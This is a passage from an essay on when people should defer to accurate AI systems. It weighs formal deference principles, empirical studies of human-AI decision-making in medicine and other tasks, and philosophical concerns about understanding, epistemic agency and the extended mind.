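Reflection also fails for experts who doubt themselves. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if it is less than certain that its opinions are the ones worth deferring to. When you suppose that certain opinions are the expert's, you assume something that a modest expert is unsure of, so you can't simply copy its probabilities. Adam Elga and others proposed a repair called New Reflection, under which you should adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert ones. Like the person who tells the system what it missed, you let the expert use information that you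 have and it lacks.

Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too weak. In their example, you think the only two possibilities are equally likely, and the expert gives whichever one is true a probability of only 20 percent. You satisfy New Reflection because the expert could work out the truth if it learned which opinions were the expert ones. But nobody should defer to the expert as it is, because you know it would lose any even-money bet it made on the question.

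"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's opinions settle it than your own, as if giving the expert power of attorney. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a principle it calls Total Trust. Under this principle, if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, is at least a certain amount, your own estimate should be at least that amount. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure. You can limit the principle to one subject, because you may trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

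This is a stricter test than accuracy. The system that is right 90 percent of the time but always reports 99 percent confidence might be good enough to choose your answers, but not to decide whether to go ahead with an operation that is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is at least 95 percent certain.

Even a well-calibrated system can fail the test if the user has evidence of her own. The doctor with 400 patients thinks that 200 of them are ill, and she is correct about 150. Treating all 200 would do 50 units of harm. If she let the system decide for these 200, it would treat 5 healthy patients and send home 15 ill ones, doing 65 units of harm. She would therefore be right to keep the decision for these patients, even though she is less accurate than the system.

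### How informative advice can make decisions worse

Good's theorem guarantees nothing to a person who misuses her evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens to such a person when she gets advice from an AI. They prove that, for common measures of error such as squared error:

benefit of AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioral penalty

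The marginal value of the AI's output is what an ideal reasoner with the person's information would gain by also seeing that output. This value is never negative. The behavioral penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are, on average, from the ideal reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

An AI's marginal value can be large even when the AI is of little use alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one of them examined the patient, a positive result would mean a 6.5 percent chance of disease, probably too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient and both flag the disease, the chance is 83.1 percent.

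Even a very accurate AI's output can add almost nothing to a person's evidence, because the AI may rely on evidence she already has. If she counts that evidence twice, she will be worse off. Suppose a lab result makes a disease 80 percent likely, or 4 to 1, and the AI's verdict relies entirely on the same result. A doctor who treats the verdict as independent confirmation multiplies 4 by 4 and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the treatment is worthwhile only above 90 percent, she will give it when she shouldn't, even though the AI interpreted the lab result correctly. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

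Amin and colleagues work out its cost in a model where the person and the AI each average pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. The person knows how good her own evidence and the AI's are, but she treats them as independent. Let t₀, t_H and t_A be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's evidence and of the AI's. Let T be their sum. The expected squared errors are:

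- person alone: 1/(t₀ + t_H)
- AI alone: 1/(t₀ + t_A)
- person with AI, neglecting correlation: 1/T + 2λt_A/T²

If the sources were independent, the person with the AI would have an error of only 1/T. The rest of the error comes from the overlap between the sources.

The table applies their formulas to a case where t₀ and t_H are both 1 and the overlap is 70 percent. Lower numbers are better, and someone with no evidence would have an error of 1.

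| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The weak AI in the top row has some new information, since an ideal reasoner would use it to reduce her error from 0.500 to 0.489. The person who double counts ends up with an error of 0.514, worse than if she had never seen the AI's output. With an AI as accurate as she is, she does better than either would alone. With a somewhat more accurate AI, she still benefits from its help, but she would do better by letting it decide.

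The amount of overlap determines which of these stages occur. If the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps her. If she knows more than half, the AI helps only once t_A exceeds (t₀ + t_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in the table. When the overlap is very high, above 75 percent with these numbers, having the person decide with the AI's help is never the best choice. She should decide alone until the AI is more accurate than she is, and then the AI should decide alone.

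An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, however good the AI became, but a person who double counts eventually does, because she gives too much weight to evidence that the AI's answer already includes. As the AI improves, the evidence that only she has matters less, until double counting hurts her accuracy more than that evidence helps it. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Training, or an interface that separates new information from old, would delay this. The researchers also suggest building systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

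Their conclusion depends on how much the AI can find out. They argue that the overlap stays roughly constant from one generation of AI to the next because a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool, but that pool can run out. Suppose t₀ is 1, t_H is 5, the AI could reach a precision of at most 5 by using all the evidence available to it, and the person already has a fifth of that evidence. By their formula, the AI would need a precision of about 16 to do better alone than the person does with its help, which it can't reach. A doctor who learns a lot by examining patients in person could be in this position, at least until sensors give the AI the same information.

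The model also covers only one kind of misuse, double counting. A person who gives the AI's answer too little weight incurs a behavioral penalty as well.

### Conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, find conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy, that hold however people combine the evidence. They need to know only whether the person's initial answer, the system's answer and the final answer were right. They start with people who always keep an answer on which they and the system agree. For such people, synergy occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

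- Human Correction: when the final answer follows the person against the system, the person is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final answer follows the system against the person, the system is right more often than not.

If the system is more accurate than the person overall, Human Correction is enough by itself. It is the override condition in a form that doesn't require independent errors. Campagner and colleagues define broken-leg cases as those where the person is right and the system is wrong. To satisfy Human Correction, she has to pick out these cases well enough that her good overrides outnumber her bad ones. That is a much stronger requirement than having some broken-leg cases, which almost anyone will.

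Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved in 2025 that a rule for combining a person's judgment with an AI system's output cannot, in general, outperform both the person and the system if it uses only their overall accuracies. To do better, the person needs to know something about the case at hand, such as how sure she is of this particular answer.

People sometimes also abandon an answer that they and the system agreed on. Synergy then requires the net gain from each kind of correction to exceed the net loss from abandoning these shared answers.

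Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a system's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer after the system disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | System alone | Final decision | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
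| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Synergy occurred in the last three tasks, and in all three the clinicians were already more accurate than the system. Human Correction failed in every task where the system was more accurate. These data are limited because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 decisions.

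The paper's explanation for the four failures is a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. The counts suggest instead that clinicians overrode the system too much. In each of the four tasks, clinicians who started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the system's correct one. On the knee scans, they kept it 238 times and switched 46 times. Clinicians would have made fewer mistakes in all four tasks by always adopting the system's answer.

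## The case that accurate deference can still cost something

People who hold the third position can accept that those clinicians should have followed the system to get more diagnoses right, and still think the clinicians would have lost something by doing so. Someone who adopts every answer the system gives may be unable to explain those answers or notice when they need revising. On this view, those abilities are part of thinking well, and an accuracy score doesn't measure them.

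The idea goes back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates points out that a guide with only a true belief about the road to Larissa will get people there just as well as one who knows the way. He says knowledge is still worth more, because people tend to lose true beliefs unless they work out the reasons for them.

### The tracking argument

Lange thinks that users must keep assessing a system's reliability and not simply assume it. Shaw and Nave suggest that people who surrender may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Together, these points support what could be called the tracking argument, because it concerns keeping track of where one's beliefs came from:

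1. Deferring to a system is rational only while certain conditions hold. For example, the question must be of a kind that the system is good at, and the system must not have developed a bias.
2. These conditions can fail. A person therefore has rational control over a belief she got by deferring only if she can check the conditions and reconsider the belief when they fail.
3. She can do this only if she knows that the belief rests on the system.
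4. Surrender can take this knowledge away, because she may not notice that she has adopted the system's answer, or may forget it later.
5. So a belief she got by surrendering can be accurate without being under her rational control.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, and it correctly answers that he can. Six months later, the company announces that the version he used often got such questions wrong. If he remembers that the answer came from the chatbot, he can check it with his pharmacist. If he thinks it came from his pharmacist, he will ignore the announcement, as he would have even if the answer had been wrong.

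The argument doesn't apply to people who know they are deferring. A programmer who knows she accepted AI-written code without reading it can go back to that code when she hears of a fault.

Premise 3 is also too strong. If a doctor warns the man against the combination, he can change his mind without remembering where he got the idea. But he can no longer use news about the source, such as the company's announcement. He will also find the doctor's warning harder to weigh, since he doesn't know whether it contradicts a chatbot or a pharmacist.

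A more serious difficulty for the tracking argument is that people forget where they learned most of what they know. In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described Sally, who read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy and no longer remembers where she learned it. Her belief still seems reasonable. A defender of the argument can answer that loss of control comes in degrees. Sally has probably heard the same thing from many other people, so one bad newspaper story would matter little. The man with the medicines has only the chatbot as a source. If he uses it every day, one fault in it could also affect dozens of his beliefs at once, and he couldn't tell which ones.

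### Can an institution do the checking?

The tracking argument assumes that the user has to do the checking. But people drive over bridges without inspecting them, because engineers have already done so. A hospital can likewise test a diagnostic system before buying it, audit its results every month, and switch it off if they get worse. The hospital's doctors could then defer to the system without monitoring anything themselves.

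Some systems already come close to this. Lange mentions medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation, work in a narrow domain and let clinicians question odd results. He also mentions specialized systems in finance and engineering that auditors check continuously. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes basing trust in AI on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and falsifiability.

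Institutional checking works well for future decisions, but it is less able to correct beliefs that people have already formed. If a hospital finds a fault in an AI system that reads scans, it can switch the system off, and its doctors will stop deferring to it even if they hadn't noticed that they were. The hospital can also look up every scan the system has read and call the patients back. Nobody keeps such a record of the opinions people have taken from chatbots. A user can search her chat history, but she would only think to do so if she suspected that an opinion came from there.

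Institutions also check AI systems by kind of question rather than answer by answer. This works better for an imaging tool, which answers only one kind of question, than for a chatbot. Auditors also don't know the details of individual cases, such as what a patient told her doctor that morning.

The institution also needs people who can judge the system independently. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that outsourcing problem-solving to AI on a large scale would erode the justification for humanity's shared knowledge, because people would have less incentive to learn and reason for themselves. This prediction is less worrying where auditors can compare a system's answers with what later happened to the patients than it is for questions that only expert judgment can settle.

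So the reply succeeds for narrow, audited tools inside an institution, but is much weaker for a general chatbot at home. Even where it succeeds, the hospital has control, not the doctor. That matters only to someone who thinks people should be able to correct their own beliefs, not just have their mistaken beliefs corrected.

### True answers without understanding

A person can remember where an answer came from and still not understand it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

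Alison Hills describes what the boy is missing as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. The boy can't spot a dangerous socket in the new house. He also couldn't say what would overturn the explanation. If the fire brigade reported that the electricity had been off all week, he would see no conflict with what his father said.

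The same can happen to a woman whose AI system correctly tells her that low iron is making her tired. She may take iron tablets and recover. But if she doesn't know that blood loss can cause low iron, she won't think to mention her stomach pains, which could be a sign of a bleeding ulcer.

Many philosophers think that telling someone something can give her knowledge but cannot give her understanding in the same way. Zagzebski, one of them, has written that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a pupil comes to understand. Kenneth Boyd disagrees in part, arguing that testimony can pass on understanding when it is easy to grasp. If the father had been talking to an adult who knew about electricity, the words "faulty wiring" might have been enough to convey understanding.

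A chatbot could help the woman understand her illness by explaining it at whatever level she likes and making up similar cases for her to try. The explanation has to be correct about iron and blood, but she doesn't need to know how the chatbot works. She will understand her illness only if she works through the explanation, and having an accurate answer gives her less reason to do that.

She may also think she has understood when she hasn't. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews evidence that people mistake other people's understanding for their own. In one study, participants reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they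 knew, and so did students who answered test questions with AI help.

Messeri and Crockett discuss scientists who use AI to model a phenomenon. A model may predict the phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy and still bear little relation to the process that produces it. A scientist who treats good prediction as explanation will think she understands the phenomenon when she can only forecast it.

They argue that more sophisticated models will not cure such illusions, and that more convincingly human-like models may make them worse. The studies they cite don't test that prediction directly, but it is plausible because users sometimes discover their ignorance when a wrong answer leads to a surprise, and a system that is nearly always right rarely surprises them in this way. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also predicts that the problem will grow as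 systems improve, because people will feel that they understand without practicing how to justify what they believe.

### Holding a belief for one's own reasons

Epistemic agency is the control people have over what they believe. People can't decide to believe that it is raining the way they can decide to open an umbrella, so some philosophers doubt that such control exists. In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion describes optimists who reply that agency requires only the capacity to respond to reasons. Kearl's *Epistemic control without voluntarism* also explains such control without supposing that people choose their beliefs at will.

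By the optimists' standard, a person fully exercises her agency when she defers to a system because she knows it has an excellent record, since she is responding to a reason. She stops exercising it when she would keep believing the system whatever happened to its record. The tracking argument is about one way this can happen.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, ask whether we should want to follow Kant's call to use our own reason. They reject the ideal of relying only on oneself and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Its typical features include both figuring things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason. A person who defers to an accurate system for good reasons therefore keeps some of her autonomy, but gives some up by not figuring out the answer herself.

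Some recent work on AI and epistemic agency is about other dangers. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science doesn't support their beliefs. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind by targeting her with propaganda or keeping her among people who agree with her. These are dangers of bad information. In his third case, which is closer to accurate deference, Claire learns of a real correlation in her society between skin color and success, and takes it as support for her racism without understanding that the correlation doesn't show what causes it.

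In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) say that a person has offloaded a belief when she adopts it because of an AI system's output, acts on it or reasons from it, and continues to do so later and in other situations. She may feel throughout that she is thinking for herself. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps going there, and in time she and others come to see her as posh. Without the chatbot's suggestion, she might have chosen Aldi, which is cheaper.

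A neighbor could have made the same suggestion with the same result. But the example does show a cost we can't measure by accuracy, because the best shop for her depends on what she cares about. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* describes a similar risk in conversation. Talking to a chatbot may help people consider more reasons, but they may also accept its wording of a thought as their own before working out what they think.

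People who defer to an AI can also lose the choice of whom to trust. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts chatbots with search engines, which gave people a list of sources to compare. Someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle lets it decide which sources have authority. If it chooses better than she would, her beliefs will be more accurate, but she no longer has a view about who deserves trust on the subject.

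Not every threat to autonomy is a cost of accurate deference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Marchegiani's argument that conversational AI is likely to reduce users' autonomy by leading them to believe falsely that it has human-like attributes. This harm comes from the false belief, so a user who didn't hold it could defer just as much and avoid the harm.

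### Everyone already depends on experts

Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, and companies trust auditors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that many people regularly use a calculator for sums. Few people believe this makes them worse thinkers. If dependence on experts is harmless, critics of deference need to explain why dependence on an accurate AI is different.

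People usually know when they are relying on a doctor, because they make an appointment and can name her afterwards. Someone who uses the same chatbot to draft an email, check a symptom and settle an argument has no such reminders that they are relying on it. A chatbot also covers more subjects. A calculator leaves the rest of a problem to its user, and a doctor doesn't advise patients on their tax returns or marriages, but a chatbot can take over a person's thinking in every subject at once, including those in which they used to think for themselves.

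These are differences of degree, and the reply is still right that nobody can understand more than a small part of what she needs to know. Accepting something she doesn't understand therefore can't always be a loss. Whether it leaves her worse off as a thinker depends on which subjects she hands over. An accountant loses little by never understanding how her antibiotics work, but she loses more if she no longer understands her clients' accounts.

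### Could a chatbot be part of the thinker?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a person's mind can include things outside her head. Their parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes, is that anything in the world counts as part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) retells their main example, in which Inga and Otto are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers where it is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

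If a chatbot could be part of its user in this way, following it would not be deference, just as Inga's relying on her memory is not. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* lists Clark and Chalmers's four conditions for this: Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past.

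A chatbot on a phone can meet the conditions of regular use and easy access. It mostly fails the condition of past endorsement, because a user can't have already endorsed an answer they are seeing for the first time. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires past endorsement.

Automatic endorsement causes more trouble. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people should not automatically endorse a language model's output, and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Awkwardly, this means that a careful user who checks the chatbot's answers keeps it outside her mind, while someone who accepts them without checking comes closer to making it part of hers.

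Requiring automatic endorsement may be too strict. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* also describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. It would be strange to deny that those names are in his memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the idea of an AI extender, which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. An extender doesn't need automatic endorsement, but it carries risks that a notebook doesn't, such as manipulating its user.

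It also matters whether the chatbot is supposed to extend a person's thinking or her beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes two claims in Clark and Chalmers's argument. One is that a calculator someone always carries may be part of how she processes information, and the other is that a notebook may hold her beliefs. A chatbot is more like the calculator. It may be part of how a person works something out, but that doesn't mean she already believes every answer it could give her.

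For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before answering. They concluded that the database of publications was not part of an extended system belonging to the chatbot. This leaves open whether a chatbot can extend the person who uses it.

Even if a chatbot can be part of a person's extended mind, the tracking argument still applies. She would need to notice if the chatbot started to fail, just as Inga needs to notice if her memory does. She would be in a worse position than Otto, because his notebook changes only when someone writes in it, while a company can update a chatbot overnight. Guingrich and colleagues warn that an update could shift the beliefs of millions of users in the same direction. The problem of understanding also remains. Otto's notebook tells him where the museum is, but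 writing a proof he can't follow in it would not make him understand the proof.

### Trading accuracy against other goods

Right answers and understanding have no common scale, but it is often clear which matters more. Suppose a system diagnoses 90 percent of a set of cases correctly, and a patient and a medical student would each get 60 percent right unaided. Both would gain 30 percentage points by deferring. For the patient, those points could decide whether she gets the right treatment. On 200 practice cases, the student would get 60 more right, but nobody's health depends on her answers. The cases are meant to teach her how to make a diagnosis, and she wouldn't learn that by copying the system's answers.

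The student can still use the system by committing to her own answer first, comparing it with the system's, and asking about the differences. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) argues that an AI that gives finished answers can weaken a student's sense of being responsible for what counts as knowledge, while one that questions and challenges her can strengthen it. The study's AI lessons were designed to prompt thinking for this reason. Once the student is treating real patients, a mistake does much more harm, so insisting on her own answer is much riskier.

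The patient needs some understanding too. The system may be right that she has a slipped disc, but whether to have surgery or wait depends partly on how much pain she can bear and how she feels about the risks. She can defer on the diagnosis and still ask for enough explanation to make that choice herself. She might also want to understand her illness for its own sake. If the diagnosis is not urgent, she could reasonably spend an evening trying to work it out before looking at the system's answer.

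When the answer is urgent, a learner can defer first and study the problem afterwards. A medical student who falls ill should accept the more accurate diagnosis, start the treatment, and study her own case when she is better.

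## Can people tell which of the system's answers to overrule?

Even when right answers matter most, the preemption and total evidence views differ on whether a person may use her own evidence to overrule a more accurate system. Whether overruling it gets more answers right depends on how well people can spot its mistakes.

### The experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

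The experiments produced 370 results, some in percent correct and others in errors or ratings of quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used an effect size called Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

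| Person with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better of the two alone, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average they did worse than the more accurate of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. The loss was largest in experiments where the AI was more accurate, and people in those experiments would have scored higher by adopting every answer it gave. Campagner and colleagues' clinical data show the same pattern, with gains only where the clinicians were already more accurate than the system.

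Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They point to an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in detecting fake hotel reviews and in classifying photographs of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

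A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Suppose people's errors were independent of the AI's, and people kept every answer they shared with the AI. Then they must have settled about 86 percent of their disagreements with the AI correctly on the birds, but only about 60 percent on the hotel reviews, where always siding with the AI would have settled 69 percent correctly.

The effect of combining people and AI on performance also depended on the type of task. The average was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive average came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

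These averages are now mainly of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models, and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely, and about 98 percent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The split by relative accuracy is more useful because, as systems improve, more tasks will fall into the group where the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone.

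### Feedback and explanations

In the meta-analysis, neither explaining the AI's answers nor reporting its confidence made a significant difference on average, though designers often hope these features will help people spot its mistakes. A later reanalysis of the same studies suggests that the lack of a difference may be because most participants had no chance to learn from the explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Without feedback, a participant might notice that the AI's explanations sometimes mentioned odd details, but she couldn't find out whether its answers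 were wrong in those cases.

When people had explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse with an AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. In the reanalysis, there was a 97 percent probability that feedback was associated with better results among studies with explanations. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

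None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback could explain the result. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. In three studies for which the researchers had answer-by-answer data, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the task included useful signals.

If the AI is better alone, feedback could raise people's scores by persuading them to overrule it less, or by teaching them to catch its mistakes. The average results in the reanalysis can't show which of these happened, but an experiment that records each override could.

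### Asking a second person

In another study, *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to evaluate the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer the question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by answering without any advice.

They compared it with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets from earlier experiments, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. In two datasets, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and in two others, endoscopists classified growths in colonoscopy videos. In the rest, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, and whether offenders would be arrested again.

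The researchers simulated the procedure rather than running it live. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what answer the procedure would have given. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled improvement of 4.45 points.

The procedure needs a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the improvement may come from this extra human judgment, since the procedure was compared with one person who received advice. Comparing it with two people who received advice would show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the judgments separate.

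Four of the datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The procedure was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these 16 conditions, about the same in two, and less accurate in three. All three exceptions involved hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51 percent of the time, so a second person's answer was barely better than chance.

The procedure had its largest advantage over advice when the first person was among the least accurate third, at 8 points compared with 1.9 points for the most accurate third. It did worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors answer first and reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements.

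### Applying the override condition

The pooled results show why advice did worse. The person disagreed with a correct AI answer in 21 percent of all cases and with a wrong one in another 13 percent. The table shows how often each kind of judge then decided against the AI.

| Who settled the disagreement | Overruled the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
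| Person who received its advice | 66% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Second person, without advice | 29% | 47% | 1.6 |

Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the ratio in the last column is higher than 21/13, or about 1.6. People who received advice were somewhat more likely to reject it when it was wrong, but their ratio was only 1.2. In every 100 cases, they corrected about 10 of the AI's mistakes and replaced about 14 of its right answers with wrong ones. They would have scored about 3.5 points higher if they had always followed the AI.

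The second person's ratio was almost exactly 1.6. By this arithmetic, the procedure corrects about as many of the AI's answers as it turns from right to wrong, so it does roughly as well as the AI alone. These calculations are only illustrative, because they use averages over ten very different tasks and the balance could differ on any one of them. In four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer how people responded to advice by comparing separate groups who judged with and without it.

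A person can lose accuracy because she can't tell good advice from bad, or because she rejects too much advice of both kinds. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well someone detects a signal from how readily she reports one. Let HR be the share of right advice she adopts after disagreeing with it, and FAR the share of wrong advice she adopts. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

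d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

d′ is zero if she can't tell right advice from wrong at all, and c is positive if she tends to reject advice whatever its quality. The pooled rates, 34 percent for right advice and 20 percent for wrong, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Someone with that d′ who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

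Suppose she kept this ability but followed the AI as often as would give her the most right answers. She would then overrule it in about 18 percent of the disagreements where it was wrong and 9 percent of those where it was right. That ratio of 2 is high enough to make her more accurate than the AI alone, but only by about half a point. On these figures, most of the loss came from overruling the AI too often, and people's ability to spot its mistakes added little even when they used it well.

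The balance between the two problems varied by task. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people's accuracy was close to chance, people could have matched the procedure just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so accepting more advice would not have been enough. People would have needed to get much better at telling which advice was right.

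Breaking ties with a second person also has a limit. It amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, so it overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. Let p be the chance that each person is right and s the chance that the AI is right. If all their errors are independent, the vote beats the AI alone only if

[p/(1 − p)]² > s/(1 − s)

If people are right 75 percent of the time and the system is right 90 percent of the time, the vote would also be right 90 percent of the time. If the system improved any further, the vote would be less accurate than the system alone. Under the same model, the vote on the hotel reviews would be right about 70 percent of the time, far below the AI's 87 percent.

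In practice, people's errors were correlated with the AI's. The second person was right in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. People tended to find the cases the AI got wrong difficult too, which makes its mistakes harder to catch.

### Radiologists

Professionals might do better than the volunteers in many of these experiments, because they know more and often have information that the system lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, both or neither.

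Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet the radiologists did no better on average when they saw its predictions. Their average error fell by 4 percent when they saw the clinical history, which gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

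When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent. Seeing the predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a probability close to zero, but did harm when it gave a middling probability. The gains and losses roughly canceled out.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence and found two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. If the prediction were independent evidence, one that should have multiplied their estimate of the odds of disease by 10 multiplied it by only about 1.8. Second, they showed a form of correlation neglect by treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, even though it was partly based on the same X-ray.

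The second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a condition, and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance. If the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, she might expect the AI to give 60 percent if the shadow were a real sign of disease. The 30 percent should then reassure her, even though it is double the overall rate. In about 22 percent of assessments, treating the AI as independent would have moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and in those assessments seeing the AI's prediction made her estimate worse on average.

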